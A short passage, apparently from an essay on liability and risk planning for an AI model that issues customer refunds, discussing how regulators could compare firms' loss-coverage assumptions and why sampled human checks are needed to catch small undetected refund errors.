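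An industry body, a regulator or an insurer could collect the results from many companies and compare what each company in a pair expects the other to pay. It could not check the total against an original loss, as a supervisor of reinsurers could. If the shop's report shows the payments company bearing £20,000, and the payments company's report shows the shop repaying that sum, both are relying on money that neither plans to provide. To make this comparison possible, companies would have to name the parties they expect to cover their losses. The model's provider could help by identifying its direct customers, though it may not know who uses the model through a supplier.

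The exercise should also include failures that are harder to notice. An error that affected only one complaint in 20 but went unnoticed for a week would affect 700 complaints and, at £100 each, could also cost £70,000. The hourly limit would probably not stop it, because the extra payments would average only about £420 an hour. To catch such an error, the shop would need people to check a sample of ordinary refunds, including those well within every limit.
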